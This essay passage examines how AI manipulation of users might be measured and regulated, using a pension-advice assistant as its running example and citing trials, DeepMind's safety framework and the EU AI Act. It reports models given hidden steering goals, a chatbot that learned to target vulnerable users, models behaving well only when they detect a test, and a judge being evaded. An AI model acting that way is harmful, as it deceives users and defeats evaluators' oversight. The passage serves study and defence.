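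The accounting is also harder than in differential privacy. The custodian knows ε because she adds the noise, whereas the operator can only estimate a message's effect from experiments or a user model. The operator would also have to record how much each message influenced each worker. That record would conflict with the rule against memory across sessions and reveal which messages work on each worker.

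### Whether small influences cancel out

One objection to budgets is that they assume the worst case, in which every message pushes the same way. If each of the 100 messages is equally likely to add or subtract 0.04, independently of the others, the total typically changes by about 0.04 × √100 = 0.4, which moves the worker from 50 percent to about 60 or 40 percent. Li and colleagues note that a later reply can also correct an earlier mistake. Differential privacy itself uses partial cancellation. Because the noise in each analysis is independent, a more precise theorem lowers the combined bound for 100 analyses from 4 to about 2.3, and this lower bound holds except with a probability of one in a million.

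The custodian can assume independence because she draws the noise at random. An operator that earns a fee for enrolments has no reason to choose messages at random. Over enough messages, even a slight bias has a larger effect than the randomness, as in the simulations by Mitelut and colleagues. If 55 percent of messages push towards the fund and 45 percent push away, the bias adds 0.4 over 100 messages, the same as the typical random change. Over 1,000 messages it adds 4, while the typical random change is about 1.3.

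Forgetting strengthens the objection. Suppose all the messages push the same way, but a tenth of the accumulated change fades before each new one. The worker's log-odds then level off at 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4, again about 60 percent. If only a hundredth fades each time, she reaches 93 percent after 100 messages. So whether many small influences matter can depend on how quickly they fade, and researchers can measure that only by following up with people later.

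### Several systems and many people

The worker probably also asks her bank's assistant, a search engine and a general chatbot about money. If five systems each have a budget of 0.5 and all favour the same kind of fund, together they can move her from 50 to 92 percent while each passes its own audit. No operator can see the others' records. The systems may well push in the same direction, since several companies can build on the same model.

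A single system can also have a large total effect through changes too small to notice in any one person. Suppose the assistant advises a million workers and raises each one's chance of enrolling from 50 to 51 percent. This produces 10,000 extra enrolments and the fees that go with them. If it deters nobody from enrolling, 500,000 of the 510,000 people who enrol would have done so anyway, and no worker can show that she is one of the other 10,000. A specification for a widely used system therefore needs to limit the average effect across users as well as the effect on each person.

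People also influence one another. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes how one family member's AI-supported certainty can lead a whole household, including people who never use AI, to accept weaker evidence. The paper offers a framework and no new data. If this process occurs, a worker is less protected by checking an assistant's advice with her colleagues, because the assistant may have already persuaded them.

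### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, provides evidence from ordinary use. It uses language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, on their *potential* to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions.

| Potential for | A severe case | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
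| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 percent. They consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows 9.5 percent for this category and about 1.2 percent for business and finance, the category closest to pensions.

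The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not observe effects accumulating across conversations. The same rate could reflect very different patterns of harm. If severe belief cases occur at random, someone who has 1,000 conversations has about a 53 percent chance of at least one. But if they all involve the same few people, most users never have one and a small group has them repeatedly. Within single conversations, the researchers found that the potential for distorted beliefs usually grew as the conversation went on, while the other two kinds mostly stayed level.

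Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had been distorted, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. This resembles Gandhi's approval of each pill. Anthropic also stresses that users usually asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", so a rule against manipulative messages would miss many of these cases. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards operate mainly on individual exchanges.

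The sample is very large, but the ratings are imprecise. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in its users or in which conversations users chose to rate.

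### Experiments lasting weeks

Experiments that assign people to different systems for several weeks can measure how small influences accumulate more directly than conversation logs or single-session trials can. The largest considered here is a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. They reported some significant effects of the assigned conditions in the first version of the paper but found none in the revised version.

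With about 327 people in each mode, the trial could reliably detect differences between modes of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the result is some evidence against larger differences. However, all nine groups used a chatbot, so comparing them would not reveal an effect common to every chatbot, and average use was about five minutes a day. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so lonelier people may have talked to it more.

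In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. A trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small effect that would matter after a year. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

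Other studies of companionship and emotional support are weaker or less direct. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* followed 149 people for five weeks. It encouraged 89 of them to use AI for social and emotional purposes, while the other 60 used AI as they normally would, so it had no group without AI either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, but this doesn't show how much the companionship itself lowered well-being.

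Ibrahim and colleagues' (2026) three-week study of flattering AI is closer to what someone writing a specification needs, because flattery is a behavior that a developer can change. According to Li and colleagues' summary, repeated use affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions.

Only one of these experiments deliberately used manipulative messages, and it is the least reliable. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks in one 40-minute session. Some of the AI's replies appealed to authority, urgency, popular opinion or altruism, and others were neutral. A week later, an index of how far the effects persisted was 0.61 for appeals to authority and 0.32 for neutral replies.

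Each participant saw several kinds of reply in the same session, so it is unclear how the researchers could attribute any effects that remained a week later to one kind. They don't report how many people completed the follow-up. They give two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, between the intensity of manipulation and people's vulnerability to it. They report a main effect size of 0.41, but their test statistic implies about 0.19. They also report that recovery was 28 percent slower after three or more manipulative exchanges, which would be direct evidence of accumulation if the finding is reliable. Until someone repeats the study with separate groups, the study is a reason to run follow-ups but not a basis for setting the fading rate in a user model.

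None of these experiments measured pension decisions, and none lasted longer than five weeks before follow-up. Li and colleagues suggest varying one feature of a system, such as its memory, while keeping the rest similar. The operator could give half its workers an assistant that remembers earlier sessions and the other half one that does not, then after a year compare the two groups' contributions and their beliefs about the charges. By then the operator would probably have replaced the underlying model, and would need some reason to think the result still applied to the new one.

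## Testing for manipulation with randomized experiments

An operator that cannot wait a year can run a randomized experiment that lasts a single conversation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so any later difference between them comes from the assistant or from chance. The operator has to make several decisions before the trial starts, because afterwards it could choose whatever suited the results.

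### Designing the trial

A worker who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds has made a mistake, so the trial can use that choice to measure harm. If the operator earns more from the expensive fund, the trial can test whether the assistant leads more workers to choose it.

The comparison group determines what the trial measures. If that group reads a leaflet, the trial measures the effect of replacing the leaflet with the assistant. If it talks to the same assistant without the instruction to promote the expensive fund, the trial measures the effect of that instruction. The second comparison is closer to a test for manipulation, but it can't detect any steering the model learned in training, because both versions would do it.

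The experiment should measure which fund workers choose. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tied each political issue to a real British petition, which gave the researchers an action to count. Opinions are easier to collect, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite earlier evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

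The margin is the largest effect the tester will tolerate, such as a rise of one percentage point. It cannot be determined by statistics alone, and someone other than the operator should set it.

The participants should resemble the workers who will use the assistant. Most trials recruit people who take online surveys for money, and people who would never sign up for a trial may respond differently.

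Finally, a stopping rule fixes how many workers will take part, or when the tester may look at the data and what she will do each time. An operator that checks every week and stops at the first favourable result gets many chances to pass by luck. The tester also needs a rule for ending the trial early if the assistant is harming people.

### Showing that an effect is small

A trial that is too small will usually produce a non-significant result even if the assistant has a real effect. Suppose 50 percent of 200 workers with the leaflet choose the expensive fund, and 55 percent of 200 workers with the assistant do. The difference is not significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +15 points. The operator could truthfully report "no significant effect" even though the assistant might be doing a great deal of harm.

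An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin. The assistant passes only if the data rule this out. The tester calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the arms and checks that the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

Suppose about half the workers choose the expensive fund in either arm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point rise with an ordinary two-sided test, each arm needs

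n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

To have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within one point, if the assistant really has no effect, each arm needs

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 43,000

In each formula, the first number in the brackets controls the risk of a wrong verdict and the second gives the 80 percent chance of success. With 43,000 workers per arm, the interval extends about 0.56 points either side of the observed difference, so the assistant passes only if that difference is below about 0.44 points. If the assistant raises the share by half a point, the tester needs about 124,000 workers per arm to show that the effect is within the margin. Wider margins require far fewer workers, about 10,700 per arm for two points and about 1,700 for five.

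The choice of outcome also affects how many conversations an experiment needs. Hackenburg and colleagues compared champion debaters they had coached with AI limited to human message length and writing speed. The difference in how far the two moved people's opinions was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That result would pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin but fail one with a one-point margin. The comparison used about 2,500 conversations. With the same number, a yes-or-no outcome near 50 percent would have given an interval of about ±4 percentage points. Ratings from 0 to 100 are more precise, partly because the analysis can adjust for each person's rating before the conversation, but they don't measure which fund a person chooses.

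Rare, severe harms need a different calculation. If each user has a probability p of suffering one, the chance that none of n users does is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 users and p = 0.001, that chance is about 5 percent. A tester who finds no severe case among 3,000 users can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent, provided she would have noticed one. A rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 cases among a million users.

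### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The 10,101 participants in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues included 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The researchers ran experiments on public policy, finance and health in each country, and randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three arms:

- **Explicit steering.** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear.
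- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had the hidden goal, but the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- **No AI.** Participants read cards that favoured one side.

Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100 on a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They rated it again after at least five exchanges with the model, or after the cards. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance in the direction the person already favoured, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the promoted side. They then asked participants whether they would commit in principle to an action, such as signing a petition or talking to an adviser, and gave them a chance to give up or risk part of their bonus.

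The reported odds ratios use the cards as the baseline, so a ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards. In finance, 314 people under non-explicit steering flipped and 190 did not, so the odds were 1.65. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.65 / 0.54, or about 3.05, which corresponds to 62 percent of people flipping under non-explicit steering and 35 percent with the cards. The table gives 95 percent intervals in brackets.

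| Domain and outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy: flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy: commitment in principle | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy: money | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
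| Finance: flipped belief | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance: commitment in principle | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance: money | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health: strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health: flipped belief | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health: commitment in principle | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
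| Health: money | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model had its largest effects on beliefs in finance, which is a concern for anyone testing a pension assistant. In health, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. This may be partly because the researchers presented the cards in the health experiments as reviews by other users. There, 46 percent of people who read opposing cards flipped, compared with 31 percent in policy and 35 percent in finance. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. A low odds ratio can therefore mean that the model is unpersuasive or that the material it is compared with is persuasive.

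The last figure in the table shows why a non-significant result is not evidence of safety. About 10 percent of people in both the non-explicit and card arms gave up part of their bonus for a supplement. The ratio was 1.02, but the interval includes anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 3. With roughly 1,100 people per arm in each domain, the researchers could have shown equivalence only to within about 6 points for an outcome near 50 percent.

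### Why cue counts and countries are hard to interpret

A language model judge found manipulative cues in 30.3 percent of policy responses under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering, yet the effects on people did not differ significantly. One reason is that a total count combines cues that went with opposite results. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in conversations where the model disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources.

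Even the separate correlations do not show what each cue does, because the researchers randomized the instructions but not the model's use of each cue. The model may have used fear mostly when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective. The judge's errors would also make any relationship harder to detect. To find out whether guilt works, a tester would have to randomize whether the model uses it.

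The differences between countries are harder still to explain. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money on policy and health, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pooled all three arms, including the people who only read cards, so they show that people in different countries changed their minds and acted at different rates, but not whether the AI had a larger effect in one country than in another. Indian participants also considered farm subsidies and a national minimum wage, while British participants considered private school fees and high-speed rail, and the funds and bonuses varied too. The researchers did not test what caused the differences. To compare the AI's effect between countries, they would have to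 estimate the difference between the AI and the cards separately in each, ideally with the same decision.

### Harmful advice and political persuasion

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a much smaller trial with a clearer measure of harm. They gave 233 people decisions about shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three harmful ones, such as a product with hidden subscription costs. Participants talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version was meant to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

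| Decisions that switched to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 percent for the first two shopping figures, but the gap is large either way. More than a quarter of shopping decisions were harmful switches even in the neutral arm, so a tester without that arm would have wrongly blamed the hidden goal for all of them. As in the policy experiments, adding tactics to a hidden goal made no detectable difference, but the groups averaged only about 39 people each, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Most participants in the shopping trial described the manipulative assistants as helpful (87 percent for the second version and 79 percent for the third), so asking users would have been a poor substitute for the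 experiment.

The largest trials of AI influence concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 issues. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. Models prompted to supply facts and evidence moved participants 10.6 points, while models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

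These results suggest another reason why manipulative cues added so little in the other two trials. If a model persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of information, adding a guilt trip should change little. Hackenburg and colleagues found further support for this in 2026. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI's speed and message length, which cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later.

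### Separating manipulation from persuasion

Not all of a 9-point change in political opinion is manipulation, because some participants will have heard a good argument for the first time. A trial that compares AI with no AI cannot distinguish these participants from those the AI misled.

Not every effect of factual claims should be treated as rational persuasion, since the claims may be false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. In the 2026 trials, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

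Testers can partly separate misleading influence from accurate information by choosing which outcome to measure. Accurate information about charges should not lead workers to choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds. If more workers in the treatment group choose it, that is evidence that something misled them, even if the tester cannot say what. However, most pension decisions have no option that is so clearly wrong.

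Extra arms can help separate manipulation from other persuasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 percent of workers enrol after reading a leaflet, 56 percent after talking to an assistant that promotes the scheme but may only make accurate statements and must show the charge, and 61 percent after talking to the operator's actual assistant. The 5-point difference between the two assistants comes from whatever the restricted one may not do. It is a manipulation effect only if the restrictions rule out everything manipulative and nothing else, so the tester still has to choose among the rival definitions of manipulation. On Klenk's account, the restricted assistant might be manipulative too, because the operator designed it to get enrolments.

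Experimenters can also warn some participants about manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the interface pointed out the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the model's aim than those of participants who saw no warnings. But a warning may also make people reject sound arguments, so manipulation did not necessarily account for 78 percent of the original effect. The study tested only a manipulative model, with and without warnings. Two more arms, using an honest model with and without the same style of warning, would show how much warnings reduce honest persuasion.

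### What a trial leaves out

An assistant can pass a large trial while manipulating a few users if it treats the rest well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Only 2 percent of these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognize them from details about their character and encouraged them, while giving the other users appropriate advice.

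An average hides manipulation that affects only a small group. Suppose the pension assistant raises the share choosing the expensive fund by 20 points among the most trusting 2 percent of workers and has no effect on the rest. The average rise is then 0.4 points, and with 43,000 workers per arm the assistant would pass the one-point equivalence test about half the time. It would be more likely to pass in a larger trial, because the true average effect is below the one-point limit. The result for severe cases has the same weakness. A sample of 3,000 users contains about 60 from this group, and finding no severe case among them only shows that the group's rate is below about 5 percent.

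The remedy is a separate test on the people most at risk. Each arm of 43,000 would include about 860 of them, enough to detect a rise of about 7 points. But the tester has to identify them before the trial, and the assistant may respond to signs of vulnerability that she did not think to measure.

Ethical constraints limit the harms that these trials can measure. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and small bonuses because they could not defend causing real harm, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental health conditions. These precautions were proper, but they mean that the trials measure mild harms in resilient people. Anyone applying the results must then extrapolate from a one-pound bonus to a lifetime's pension, or to the significant harm that some laws require for a violation.

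A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Details such as funds that do not exist, or participants who all open with the same question, could reveal that a trial is a test. The operator could reduce this risk by running the trial inside the live service, with consent, and checking that the assistant sends frightening messages equally often in the trial and in ordinary use. If the rates differ, the trial did not measure how the assistant behaves in ordinary use.

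A test result may no longer hold after the model is updated. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The March version moved opinions 3.5 points further, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. A developer that had shown equivalence within one point for the August version would have had no reason to assume it for the March version.

### Simulated users and automated judges

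Testing tens of thousands of people after every update is expensive, so developers also have language models play the user and judge the conversation. This lets them study situations too dangerous for volunteers, but developers still have to show that simulated conversations resemble real ones.

Akbulut and colleagues generated policy conversations with simulated participants as well as real ones. With simulated participants, the judge found manipulative cues in 64.5 percent of responses under explicit steering and 22.3 percent under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates in conversations with people. The researchers think the difference probably arose because simulated participants interact differently. When the model was instructed only to help with the decision, the judge found manipulative cues in 1.9 percent of responses to simulated participants.

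The simulation in *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the effect on the user. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 models each advised a user played by GPT-4o for four turns. A version of GPT-4o then scored their use of 15 manipulation strategies. The total score had a correlation of −0.89 with the simulated user's resistance, so more manipulation was strongly associated with less resistance. Akbulut and colleagues did not find as clear a relationship in real people. One possible explanation is that Yue and colleagues correlated 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging removes the variation between conversations. Another is that the simulated user's responses may reflect GPT-4o's assumptions about how people respond to manipulation. Under either explanation, a tester has little reason to use the simulated user's resistance in place of a trial with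 real people.

Judges work best on obvious cases. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used matched experts on 94.8 percent of clear examples, but matched lay raters on only 57.3 percent of a set of harder cases. The human raters also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement in a small sample was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.05 between experts and lay raters. Better software will not entirely fix this disagreement, because part of it is the old dispute about what manipulation means.

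Williams and colleagues similarly found that language models could recognize the therapy chatbot's open encouragement of harmful behaviour but often missed subtler steering. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users from the original model. When the researchers used a judge to remove bad conversations from training, a booking assistant stopped lying about having made bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch.

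Results on one task also don't reliably predict results on another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks and found the rankings almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product. A pension operator would therefore learn little from a model's score on political arguments. It could use simulated workers to search for bad messages in its own service, then spend its budget for human trials on those that look most dangerous.

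### How developers use the results

Google DeepMind has built such trials into its rules for releasing models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation that September, and version 3.1, from April 2026, lists it among the risks of misuse. The company is supposed to have mitigation plans ready if a model reaches a level. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation level exploratory and says the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are the foundation for its tests of models against it, including Gemini 3 Pro.

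A capability level concerns whether someone could misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The explicit-steering arm matters most for that purpose, since a person with bad intentions would give such instructions. But the pension operator needs to know what its assistant does under the operator's own instructions, and a model far below the capability level could still lead thousands of workers into the expensive fund.

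Both uses depend on who sets the threshold and interprets the result. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

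## Applying the legal tests for prohibited manipulation

Google DeepMind decides for itself whether a model has reached its manipulation level. A company that operates a pension assistant in the European Union also faces legal tests, which regulators and courts apply. The main ones are in Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. Its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies that break them up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

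### The elements of the two bans

Article 5(1)(a) covers anyone who places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, but only if all of the following conditions are met. The system must use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

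Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic ...", whatever technique they use. The conditions on distortion and harm are the same, but nobody has to show that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

The table sets out what evidence could bear on each element. Its entries are inferences from the Act and the guidelines.

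| Element | From the system | From a trial | Left to a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique (a) | Transcripts, instructions and how the operator selected the messages | Whether people notice the technique | Whether it undermines autonomy |
| Exploited vulnerability (b) | Which facts about people affect the messages | Whether the effect is larger in the protected group | Whether a person's situation counts as "specific" |
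| Objective of distorting behaviour | The training objective and internal documents | Little | What the objective was, if the documents conflict |
| Effect of distorting behaviour | Little | How choices differ from those of a comparison group | Which comparison is right, and how large a change is material |
| Appreciable impairment (a) | Whether the relevant facts were on the screen | What people understand when they decide | How much impairment is appreciable |
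| Decision not otherwise taken | Little | How many people decided differently, but not which ones | Whether a particular person would have decided differently |
| Significant harm or its likelihood | The price and terms of what the system promotes | How many people end up worse off in the short term | How much harm is significant, and whether the operator could have foreseen it |

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission interprets "subliminal" broadly. Its examples include images shown too briefly to notice and "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. An assistant might qualify if it displayed the employer's matching payment prominently to keep workers from noticing the annual charge, although few people would ordinarily call that subliminal.

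A technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended it. The Commission, citing the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, notes that a system can learn manipulation from its training data. Incidental manipulation does not count, provided the developer took appropriate preventive measures. An authority therefore needs to distinguish learned manipulation from accidents, and a causal influence diagram could help. If the developer trained the assistant to increase enrolments and fear increases them, frightening messages look less like an accident.

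The Commission also counts it as a deceptive technique when a system learns to recognize that someone is evaluating it and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. If significant harm was likely, an assistant could therefore break the ban partly because it passed the operator's trial by behaving well only until the trial ended.

Either an objective or an effect is enough. The effect need not have occurred yet, but scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life impact must sufficiently indicate that it is likely. A randomized trial would be strong evidence that the effect is likely, though an authority could act without one.

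According to the Commission, a person can make an informed decision only if she understands the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. A tester should therefore quiz workers about the assistant as well as the pension. Many people would probably do badly on questions about the assistant even if it were honest, so the tester would have to compare their scores with those of workers who used an honest version.

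A trial cannot identify which workers would have decided differently. The legal test partly avoids this problem because it is based on how an average member of the targeted group would respond. The Commission borrows this approach from consumer law, where the test is not statistical and does not require a fixed percentage of people to be affected. When manipulation is highly personalized, an authority may instead consider its effect on specific individuals.

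Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission lists factors for judging whether it is significant, including its severity, its cumulative effects, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. But the effect on each individual must also be material and significant. If an assistant cost a million workers €2 each, the harm would probably not meet this condition, although it would total €2 million.

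Significant harm can sometimes be calculated without a trial. Suppose the assistant steers a worker with €100,000 in her pension into a fund that charges 1 percent a year, when an otherwise identical fund charges 0.1 percent. If both grow by 5 percent a year before charges, after 25 years she has about €267,000 instead of €331,000. That €64,000 loss is hard to call insignificant, and an actuary can predict it on the day she chooses the fund.

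### What counts as lawful persuasion

The ban on manipulation does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as transparent influence that gives accurate information, explains the system's objectives and leaves people able to evaluate what they are told. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can also matter. In one of the Commission's examples, an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it discloses them and users freely agree.

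Being open about a technique is not a complete defence, however, because the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. For example, announcing a guilt trip does not by itself make it lawful.

Other parts of the distinction are less helpful. The Commission suggests that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns their interests. But the pension operator earns a fee whether it informs workers or frightens them, and some of the workers it frightens will be better off. The Commission also treats compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, as a sign of lawful persuasion. Compliance is useful evidence, but this criterion is partly circular because it uses lawfulness to define lawful persuasion.

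### Two versions of the pension assistant

The first version fills in 8 percent on the enrolment form and includes a note disclosing the operator's role and fee. The worker can change the figure or decline in one step.

A trial would almost certainly find that more workers enrol with this version than with a blank box. Some of them have therefore taken a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which satisfies one element of Article 5(1)(a). The technique is harder to classify. It relies on inertia, which often persists after disclosure, so a lawyer could argue that workers can see the influence but not resist it. But a worker who reads the note has the relevant facts. If workers understand their options as well as people given a blank box, it would be hard to show that the default impaired their ability to decide. Most would also gain from the matching payment, so significant harm is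 unlikely. The default is probably lawful, unless it puts workers into the expensive fund or commits people in serious debt to contributions they can't afford.

The second version infers from earlier conversations which workers are anxious about old age. It sends them the message about being poor at eighty and everyone else a plain explanation. The European Commission gives a similar example of personalized manipulation, in which a system uses personal data or individual vulnerabilities to tailor highly persuasive messages. The Commission also classes a system as manipulative if it secretly infers consumers' emotions so that it can offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. An auditor could show the targeting by replaying conversations and changing only the anxiety score. A trial could then measure whether the message changes anxious workers' choices and whether they understand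 the charges less well after reading it.

Whether the ban applies still depends on what the assistant sells. If it frightens a worker into the fund that costs her €64,000, all the elements may be present. A cheap pension with a generous matching payment is unlikely to cause her significant financial harm, so her distress would have to be serious enough to count as psychological harm. The Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. An operator could make the same argument about the cheap pension. Article 5(1)(a) combines a process condition with an outcome condition, so it does not cover a system that meets only the process condition.

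Article 5(1)(b) may not protect the anxious worker either. The Commission excludes states such as loneliness that anyone may experience, and general anxiety about old age seems similar. The position changes if the assistant targets people because they are over-indebted or recently unemployed. It may also change if the assistant uses a proxy for such circumstances, since the Commission's examples include advertising predatory financial products in low-income postcodes. Choosing customers by their phone model is not enough. An auditor who finds that a worker's pay affects the messages would therefore need to know whether the assistant is singling out people in poverty or just adjusting its advice to income.

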